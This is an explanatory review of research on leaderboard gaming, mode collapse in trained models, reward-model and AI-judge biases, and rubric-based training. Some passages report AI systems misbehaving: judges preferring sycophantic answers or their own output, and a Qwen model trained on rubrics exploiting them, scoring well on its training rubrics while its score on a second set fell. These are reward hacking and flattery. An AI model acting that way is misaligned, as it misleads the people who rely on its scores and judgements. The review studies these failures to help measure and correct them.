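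Even a perfect correction would only stop style from affecting the rankings. It would not reward a model for writing differently from its competitors or for varying its own answers. If every model on a leaderboard adopted the same headings and cheerful tone, the style differences would be close to zero, and the correction would change almost nothing.

### Choosing the best of many private variants

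Developers can also raise their scores by testing several variants of a model privately, which Arena allows, and selecting the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined data from about two million Arena contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in one month before it released Llama 4. Employees of Cohere, a competing developer with its own models on the site, co-wrote the paper.

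One effect of picking the highest score is that luck inflates it. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and each receives 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Random variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. On a recent version of Arena's uncorrected text ranking, only 23 points separated first place from fifth.

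The other effect is a real lean towards the style voters like, which will keep winning votes after release. Meta's case seems to have involved deliberate tuning as well as selection. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena called the experimental Llama 4 Maverick "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Maverick was one of the models that fell in the rankings when Chen and colleagues corrected for tone.

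*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena publish the score of every variant, with no option to withdraw it, and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. It also warns about the data developers receive from the site. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test set built from similar prompts.

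LMArena disputed the charge of favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Some of the Cohere models were probably variants that the researchers had entered for the study.

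Arena replied that the bias from selection "vanishes rapidly" as fresh votes arrive. This is a good answer when a model is overrated through luck, since new votes pull its score back towards its true level. But if a model was selected for its crowd-pleasing style, new voters would keep preferring it. Style control removes the part of that advantage that comes from length and formatting, but not the rest.

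Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. It did not adopt the proposal to publish every score. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, only the developer sees the results of an unreleased variant.

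## How does a preference for familiar text make answers alike?

If raters slightly prefer familiar wording, training can amplify that preference until a model gives nearly the same answer every time, even when many good answers exist. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, the most probable value of a distribution. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about a coffee that got mugged. The paper attributes much of the problem to typicality bias, a preference among raters for predictable text. Its evidence that raters have this bias is fairly good, but how much of the sameness the bias causes is much less clear, because other parts of training also narrow a model's answers.

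### How a small bias sharpens a distribution

The idea comes from psychology. People tend to like what they have met before, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of that answer under the base model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' bias. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt. When $\alpha$ is zero, raters reward only quality.

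The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Putting the biased reward into that formula takes three steps:

1. The exponential of a sum is a product, so $e^{r/\beta}$ splits into $e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}$, $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ and $e^{\epsilon/\beta}$.
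2. The middle factor equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The noise factor is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.
3. The formula already contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ once, so the exponents add up to $1 + \alpha/\beta$.

The result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

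Suppose a base model knows two equally good jokes and tells them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. Without the bias, $\gamma$ would be 1 and the split would stay at 0.6 to 0.4.

The effect is stronger when one answer is more likely than each of many others. Suppose the base model tells one joke with a probability of 19% and nine others with 9% each, and all ten are equally good.

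| γ | Share of the favourite joke | Chance that two people get the same joke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | 16% |
| 5 | 82% | 68% |

Raising the probabilities to a power works much like lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are.

Typicality matters mainly between answers of similar quality, since a small difference in quality can outweigh it. In the two-joke example with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, the less familiar joke becomes as likely as the other if its true reward is 0.08 higher, a difference that would win it 52% of votes from unbiased raters. So the argument applies best to requests with many answers of nearly equal quality, such as jokes, stories and names.

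The derivation also treats the base model and the reference model as the same. The reference model has usually had some fine-tuning, so the formula is only approximate.

### Do raters prefer typical text when correctness is equal?

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers that responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, which gave 6,874 pairs. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Using logistic regression, they predicted which answer in each pair had the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in that average.

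The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation ahead in typicality had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. That is slightly more than the 56% for a similar lead in length on Arena, although the raters and prompts differed. When all 28,283 pairs were used, with a control for correctness, $\alpha$ was 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

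In a second check, with five smaller base models and four preference datasets, the models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52–62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the check did not match answers on correctness, and a base model may give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. GPT-4 also supplied the preferences in one dataset, so not all of the results concern human taste.

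Even the matched pairs don't control for clarity, relevance or completeness. A base model gives a garbled or rambling sentence a low probability, and raters have good reason to dislike it, so some of the bias estimated by the regression may be a preference for real quality. Raters also miss errors, so answers with equal correctness ratings may not be equally correct. In a cleaner test, raters would compare two versions of one answer with the same content and equal clarity, one in stock phrases and the other in fresh wording.

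### Why the measured bias does not give γ

The measured $\alpha$ of 0.57 can't go straight into the formula. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens, while the regression used the average per token. Ignoring this difference at $\beta$ = 0.1 would give a $\gamma$ of 6.7, and the joke with a base probability of 0.6 would rise to 94%.

For two jokes of 20 tokens each, the difference in averages is one-twentieth of the difference in sums. The matching $\alpha$ for whole answers is therefore 0.57/20, or 0.0285, and $\gamma$ is only about 1.29. The probability of the familiar joke then rises from 60% to 63%, which is too small a change to call a collapse.

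The bias can still matter for longer answers, because small differences per token add up. At $\beta$ = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 in average log-probability multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{0.57}$, or about 1.8, whatever its length. A weaker drift penalty would increase the effect. However, this conversion works only for answers of equal length. Taken literally, the formula for whole answers implies that raters favour short ones, since every extra token lowers the total probability. But Arena's voters tend to prefer longer answers.

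*Verbalized Sampling* doesn't compare a model trained on ordinary preference data with one trained on data with the typicality bias removed, a comparison that would show how large the effect is. The claim that biased ratings lead to mode collapse therefore rests on the formula and on the general observation that diversity falls during training.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, the remedy named in the paper's title, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The user can then keep the whole set or draw one joke at random, weighted by the stated probabilities.

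The reasoning starts from a model so collapsed that it always gives the single most probable response to a prompt. It tells the same joke every time it is asked for one, but if it is asked for five, its answer contains five jokes, even though the list is always the same. If the list also gives a probability for each joke, it can approximate how often the base model would have told each one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 30 answers for each of 100 prompts per task. The list and probability prompts produced five answers per call. They measured diversity by how much the answers to a prompt differed in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score quality. The table gives averages across models.

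| Task | Diversity: one answer per request | Diversity: plain list | Diversity: list with probabilities | Quality, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 61.9, 61.2, 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59.3, 56.9, 56.5 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 84.0, 82.8, 82.8 |

Verbalized sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over single requests, but asking for a plain list without probabilities achieved 59–89% of that gain. Human raters saw a clearer benefit from the probabilities in two of the three tasks. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for verbalized sampling. Poems scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. For jokes, the scores were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so the list accounted for nearly all of the increase. Each task used only one model, so these results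 may not hold for other models.

The average quality scores fell only slightly, but the change varied widely between models. With verbalized sampling, poem quality fell from 68.6 to 63.7 for GPT-4.1 and from 48.7 to 41.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the judge, gained the most, rising from 60.6 to 69.7. A variant that tells the model to think step by step first did better on poems, with an average diversity of 25.8 and quality of 64.7.

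More varied answers to factual questions could mean more wrong ones. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, the first or most probable answer was right 31.0% of the time with single requests and 32.9% with verbalized sampling. On 353 harmful requests, refusals fell from 98.2% to 97.5%, which Zhang and colleagues report as statistically insignificant. These tests show no sign of serious harm to accuracy or safety.

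Some questions have many correct answers. When asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times and named only two states. With verbalized sampling, it named California five times and covered 20 states. Across 40 such questions and several models, 100 answers covered an average of 10% of the known correct answers with single requests, 64% with a plain list and 67% with verbalized sampling.

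The probabilities matter more when the aim is to reproduce how often each answer occurs. In a test on the same question about states, the probabilities GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet generated were closer to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web pages than a list that weighted every state equally. The test used only one toy question, and the web pages were a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data.

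Generating five answers takes longer and costs more than generating one. Answers also tend to get worse as the list gets longer, so *Verbalized Sampling* recommends making several calls for a few answers each instead of one call for all of them.

### What did later work find?

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports the idea that a model can describe a range of options even when it cannot choose among them at random. On prompts that called for an even random choice, more than 94% of calls gave the same option. In some cases, the gap between the options' log-probabilities exceeded 14, giving odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would halve the gap but still leave odds of more than a thousand to one. The paper attributes the failure to instruction tuning, an explanation that does not require bias among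 raters.

Later work also supports asking for a plain list. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared prompts that asked for one answer, two answers or all valid answers, and got the most diverse set by asking for all of them. Their score counts distinct answers and weights each by its quality. A user who wants ten ideas therefore has good reason to ask for a list, and can easily try adding probabilities.

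The success of either prompt shows that the alternatives are still available in the trained model, but not why single answers become alike. In one open model family, Tulu 3, preference training cut the diversity of single answers from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3, and verbalized sampling brought diversity back to about 15. Any cause that narrows a model's first choice without removing the alternatives could produce this pattern.

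### Optimisation can favour the majority without biased raters

Suppose 51% of people prefer coffee to tea, and a reward model captures this exactly. A model trained only to maximise the average reward would always suggest coffee. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses such a 51–49 split to show that even a perfect reward model can lead to a one-sided result.

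The drift penalty reduces the effect but does not make the model match the raters. If the reference model suggests coffee and tea equally often, the trained model suggests coffee 51% of the time at $\beta$ = 1, 60% at $\beta$ = 0.1 and 98% at $\beta$ = 0.01.

The penalty also passes on the reference model's leanings. At $\beta$ = 1, the trained model's odds of giving one answer over another are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If the reference model suggests coffee nine times as often as tea and raters are evenly split, the trained model still suggests coffee 90% of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the trained model practically ignores a minority preference. When they drew two random answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave one answer almost all of the pair's combined probability.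 They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, because each extra token lowers an answer's total probability.

For answers that resemble normal language, their remedy replaces the drift penalty with a bonus that grows as an answer becomes less probable. In theory, a 51–49 preference then produces a 51–49 split. In one setting with Llama-2-7B, the measured mismatch with the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57. But the closer match didn't bring more variety. Entropy, the paper's measure of output diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254.

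*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that the drift penalty only resists it. The two papers agree that maximising reward without any penalty makes a model settle on a single answer. They differ on whether the main problem with the usual penalty is that it gives the model a flawed target or that it does too little to prevent the collapse.

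Typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text, can work together with this mechanism. The bias creates a small difference in reward between equally good answers, and optimisation amplifies that difference. Optimisation would also amplify a preference for headings or flattery, so removing typicality bias alone wouldn't prevent collapse.

### Supervised fine-tuning can narrow answers first

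*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures how much diversity disappears during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the step before preference training. The study generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks with Olmo 3, an open model family with published versions from every stage of training. The table shows changes in semantic diversity as percentages of the base model's level.

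| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think, the reasoning version, lost most of its diversity before preference training began. Its training examples came from only two other models, which may explain the large loss. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and it lost more diversity during preference training. Instruct's first figure includes a partial recovery because its fine-tuning started from Think, which had already lost diversity.

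These results count against typicality bias as the main cause in Olmo 3, but they don't rule it out. The models that wrote the fine-tuning examples had been through their own later training, so their answers could have carried an earlier preference for familiar text into the data. The experiment also didn't vary the data while keeping everything else fixed.

RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without a drift penalty, and kept 93% of its diversity. Maximising reward therefore does not have to cause a severe collapse in diversity within a realistic amount of training. However, RL-Zero's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was only 50–61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

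Some of the lost variety is no real loss, since a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. They also cite a finding that preference-tuned models can keep more diversity than others among high-quality answers. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred Think and Instruct to the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, even though their stories had become much more alike. The judge compared single stories, so it could not penalise this similarity.

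*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an experiment with a different result, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. After preference training, for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, every answer had the same meaning. That figure is hard to interpret, because agreement on a factual question is desirable if the answer is right.

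Training examples can explain some clichés. The same paper describes work that traced one model's frequent use of Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Other models repeat different details, such as the name Elara in Google's Gemma. A general preference for common wording is unlikely to explain such unusual names.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, suggest two reasons why fine-tuning makes a model's answers less varied: the model learns the dominant patterns in a small dataset and neglects the rare ones, and it forgets some of the variety it learned from the web. They increased diversity with a training rule that gives more weight to rare patterns and discourages overconfidence. But fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026)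 found that some models give answers more varied than the target data, and that fine-tuning can bring diversity closer to the target whether it starts too low or too high.

Karouzos and colleagues found that turning off the Think model's step-by-step reasoning didn't restore diversity, and they conclude from this that prompting or other changes after training cannot fix the collapse by themselves. They did not test lists or verbalized sampling, so their result doesn't contradict the recovery in Tulu 3.

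### Chat formatting can trigger the narrow behaviour

Chat assistants usually receive a request inside a template, with markers for the user's turn and the assistant's turn. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared this template with a plain instruction on the same five models, across nine tasks. The plain instruction gave more diverse answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. When they asked one model for 1,024 random news items, the plain instruction produced a mix of sports, health, politics and other topics, while the template produced mostly science news.

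Removing the special markers but keeping plain labels for the two speakers recovered only part of the diversity. With the full template, the model's choices early in the answer were also more predictable, which may limit how the rest of the answer can vary. Yun and colleagues suggest that models learn during fine-tuning to associate the chat format with a limited range of responses.

One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Its diversity score for completing short stories was 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without it. The effect therefore doesn't require preference ratings, although they may add to it. Some of the extra variety may be unhelpful, since a model without its usual format may be more likely to stray from the task.

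## Do reward models and AI judges share these preferences?

Reward models and AI judges share many of these preferences, and some of their preferences are stronger than people's. In controlled tests, they chose vague answers much more often than human raters did. AI judges from 2026 still tend to rank AI-written text above text by human experts, but the evidence that they do so because they favour predictable wording is mixed. Much of the judges' apparent preference for their own answers came from uncertainty about hard questions.

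### Answer pairs that differ in one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of answers built to differ mainly in one of five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

For each feature, the researchers took answers to 100 questions and had a language model rewrite them to add the feature. For example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can also change other things, such as the flow of a sentence, so the model then rewrote each result to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewritten versions.

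Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then tested four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They calculated skew, the share of pairs in which a model picks the answer with the added feature, and miscalibration, the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. If people pick the jargon version in 30 of 100 pairs and a reward model picks it in 60, their skews differ by 30 points and they disagree on at least 30 pairs.

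On average, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the figure was above 50%, which is worse than chance. Both the reward models and people strongly favoured lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The AI judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The reward models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise, because when opinion is evenly split, the majority vote of three people depends partly on chance, and even a perfect model of average taste would often fail to predict it.

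The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had lists, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. A reward model can apparently turn a slight preference in its training data into a much stronger one.

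### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues added new examples to the training data to reduce the bias. They found pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They trained the reward model on these pairs to still prefer the original chosen answer.

After this training, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between models' and people's skews fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

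Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured those two features more than people did. The added examples always put the feature in the losing answer, so a model trained on them learns to penalise it even where readers have good reason to like it. Developers therefore need to measure human preferences first and add such examples only for features that the reward model overvalues.

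### When several answers are equally good

Many requests have several good answers, and a reward model should score those answers about equally. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* by collecting 31,250 human labels on answers to 50 open-ended prompts. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the two answers in each of 500 pairs. The researchers compared these labels with the scores of six reward models and four AI judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers.

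All three kinds of score matched human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality, and when raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give unequal scores to answers that people like equally, and that training then favours some of those answers over others.

Training amplifies small differences in reward. If two answers are equally good and equally common before training, but the reward model scores one 0.3 higher, training at $\beta$ = 0.1 makes that answer about 20 times as likely as the other. Opposite tastes among raters cancel out in an average, but a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so its error favors the same answers throughout training. This error can reduce variety even if it is unrelated to style or familiarity.

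The lower correlations don't show that the scoring errors are larger for such answers, because restricting the range of quality lowers a correlation by itself. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}} = 0.71$$

Now keep only answers of similar quality, so that the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.3 while the error stays the same:

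$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2}} = 0.29$$

Narrowing the range of ratings doesn't change the judge's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues narrowed it when they formed their similar-quality groups partly by removing answers with unusually high or low ratings. Disagreement among raters also bunches the average ratings together, because an answer with ratings spread from 1 to 5 must have an average near the middle. Comparing the size of the judge's errors in each group would be a fairer test. But the argument about training doesn't depend on the errors being larger in these groups, since an ordinary error is enough to give two equally good answers different scores.

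### Which evaluators recognise good writing?

Professional writers can judge prose in more detail than most crowdworkers. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which contains 4,729 judgements of which of two texts is better written. Experts made the judgements in four of the datasets, and Arena voters made those in the fifth. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each evaluator picked the preferred text. The average weights all five datasets equally, including a small one of long texts that the table leaves out.

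| Evaluator | AI against human text | AI drafts and expert edits | Human against human text | Arena votes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| o1 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 90.3 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Pangram AI detector | 100.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| Model trained on expert edits | 99.8 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |

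GPT-4o scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when one text was by a person, because it nearly always chose the AI text. The Skywork reward model scores 93% on RewardBench, but a high score there is weak evidence that it can judge prose.

The best evaluator learned from 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. It was trained on pairs in which the edited version counted as better, and on the writers' scores for each paragraph before and after editing. This approach doesn't need separate preference votes, because the edits show what the writers wanted to change.

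Part of the expert-edit model's success may come from recognising AI text. Pangram, a program that only detects such text, had a higher average score than every untrained evaluator. But the expert-edit model also did well on pairs of human-written texts, where detecting AI text doesn't help. It predicted Arena votes no better than chance, which suggests that professional writers and Arena's voters reward different things.

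Chakrabarty and colleagues then asked nine experienced writers to rank three versions of each of 100 AI drafts. These were the original draft, a random AI edit, and the one their model scored highest among 20 AI edits. The top-scored edit had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. When any two versions were compared, the writers preferred the one the model scored higher 66% of the time. This agreement was 55% when the two scores were within half a point of each other and 80% when they were more than three points apart. A developer could trust large differences in the score and treat small ones as ties.

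### Do judges from 2026 do better?

OpenAI's o3 did much better on this benchmark than its predecessor o1, so the older results may understate what current models can do. But recent tests still find a preference for AI text. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from published computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then compared the replacement with the original, in both orders. They preferred the AI version in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which one judged. When they scored the sections against a rubric, a list of criteria that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, the AI version always scored higher.

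The study assumes that the published section is better, without asking readers to compare the two. *LitReview Arena* (2026) had experts make that comparison for literature reviews, and they ranked the human drafts first. A Qwen judge, however, gave human writers an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490. A gap that wide implies that the judge almost never chose a human review. It did better at checking whether a review covered the expected papers, where its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.55.

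The pattern also appears in fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories from an online writing forum with 100 by five recent models. On average, people rated the creativity of the human stories 3.16 out of 5 and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. The human raters' averages are imprecise because each story had only about two ratings. Most raters were native Italian speakers, and the Italian versions of the human stories were translated by Gemini, which may have made them read more like AI text.

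AI judges do better when both texts come from AI. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. An AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other (58%). With only ten pairs, the judge's true rate could be from 54% to 80%.

Low agreement between experts limits how well any judge can score when it is compared with them. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements of this agreement, using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Experts' kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.48 on tests of narrative craft, and averaged 0.17 across 48 studies of peer reviewers of academic manuscripts. A judge that matches one expert only 65% of the time may therefore be about as good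 as a second expert.

A high correlation can also make a judge look better than it is. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of business decisions, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores correlated with human scores more strongly than the human scores correlated with one another. But the judge rated the best models too high and the worst too low. Exaggerating these differences doesn't in itself lower the correlation, and can even raise it by separating the models more clearly.

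Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) used five judges, three of them versions of GPT-5.4, to evaluate creative answers. The judges rarely had opposite preferences about quality or novelty, but they agreed less about diversity. The test had no human ratings, so agreement could reflect good judgement or a shared bias.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

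A model that judges its own answers could inflate its score. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), leading models judged the same comparisons as medical specialists. They generally agreed with the specialists on the best system, but not on the order of the others. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its average rank correlation with the specialists was −0.2.

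However, a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. To test for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, its original choice isn't evidence of self-preference.

On AlpacaEval questions, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B chose its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time. It chose other models' inferior answers almost as often, which left only 4.9 points of self-preference. Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, and the same comparison left a substantial 22.9 points of self-preference. Across the experiments, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

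Most of the judges in that study were small or dated, so GPT-5.5 may behave differently. The method also cancels out any preference that applies equally to the judge's own answers and those of other models, so a judge could pass the test and still favour AI text over human text.

### Do judges favour predictable text?

One proposed explanation for both preferences is familiarity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so typical text has low perplexity. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), Wataoka and colleagues had earlier suggested that judges favour their own answers as part of a wider preference for text with low perplexity.

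The judge's scores in Tutone and colleagues' study fit this account. Scores for all eleven qualities, including originality and novelty, fell as perplexity rose. But people's scores also tended to fall slightly, and difficult or disjointed prose can deserve a lower score. Among the AI stories alone, the link between perplexity and the judge's scores disappeared or reversed slightly, but nearly all of those scores were at or near the maximum, so there was little variation to explain.

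If training makes a model's writing more predictable, it might also make the model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, using published versions of two 7-billion-parameter models from successive stages of training. The trained models' stories were less surprising per token than the base models', by 7–9% in one family and 24–25% in the other. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one rose by as much as one percentage point. The data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

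The two researchers then tried to build story pairs that differed in predictability but not in quality. Raising the temperature made stories less predictable, but it also introduced contradictions, such as a river that was both missing from a map and drawn on it. In a small blind reading, they preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. A judge that made the same choices might be favoring coherence rather than predictability.

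The wording of the question had a much larger effect. One trained judge preferred a story with its words in random order to the original 87% of the time when asked which was "more creative", but chose the original 88% of the time when asked which was "better". None of the trained judges passed this test with "creative", although both base models did. Anyone who uses a small model to score creativity should run this test first.

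### What can rubrics and expert examples repair?

A rubric helps only if it rewards the right things. The rubrics that failed in Li and colleagues' test were mostly checklists of a paper's claims, methods and results. An AI section that summarised the whole paper met more of their criteria than a human section that deliberately left things out.

To improve the rubrics, they had a language model repeatedly revise the instruction that generates them, aiming to raise the scores of expert sections relative to AI sections. On five held-out papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for expert sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for AI sections. The new criteria rewarded selectivity, concision and a clear focus on the section's purpose.

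Because this method assumes that the human text is better, the rubrics could end up only detecting AI writing. But well-written human papers outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poorly written ones by 0.37. If the rubrics only detected AI writing, these gaps would probably be similar.

Li and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with the new rubrics as its reward. In small blind comparisons, they themselves preferred the trained model's paper sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. Gains on Wikipedia articles were much smaller, and they suspect that the judge used in training was too weak. Another weak judge, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked AI stories and Wikipedia sections above human ones even with the improved rubrics.

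A model can also exploit a good rubric. After one round of training on paper sections, the Qwen model scored higher than the human originals on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on a second set of rubrics fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Another round of training, on the second set, fixed this. In the story task, training raised the average sentence length from 13 words to 27, while the human originals averaged 17. Li and colleagues then added a reward, computed by a simple program, for matching human sentence lengths, punctuation and similar features. The average fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed the same.

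## Why does right-or-wrong marking reward guessing, and do penalties help?

Right-or-wrong marking avoids most of the biases of voters and AI judges, but it gives guessing an advantage over "I don't know". Subtracting points for wrong answers removes that advantage and changes which models rank highest. But many models barely change their behaviour when the prompt states a penalty, and models trained with one can become so cautious that they withhold many correct answers.

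### Why a guess never scores worse

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who bluff in an exam. By hallucinations they mean plausible but false statements. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score under right-or-wrong marking is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

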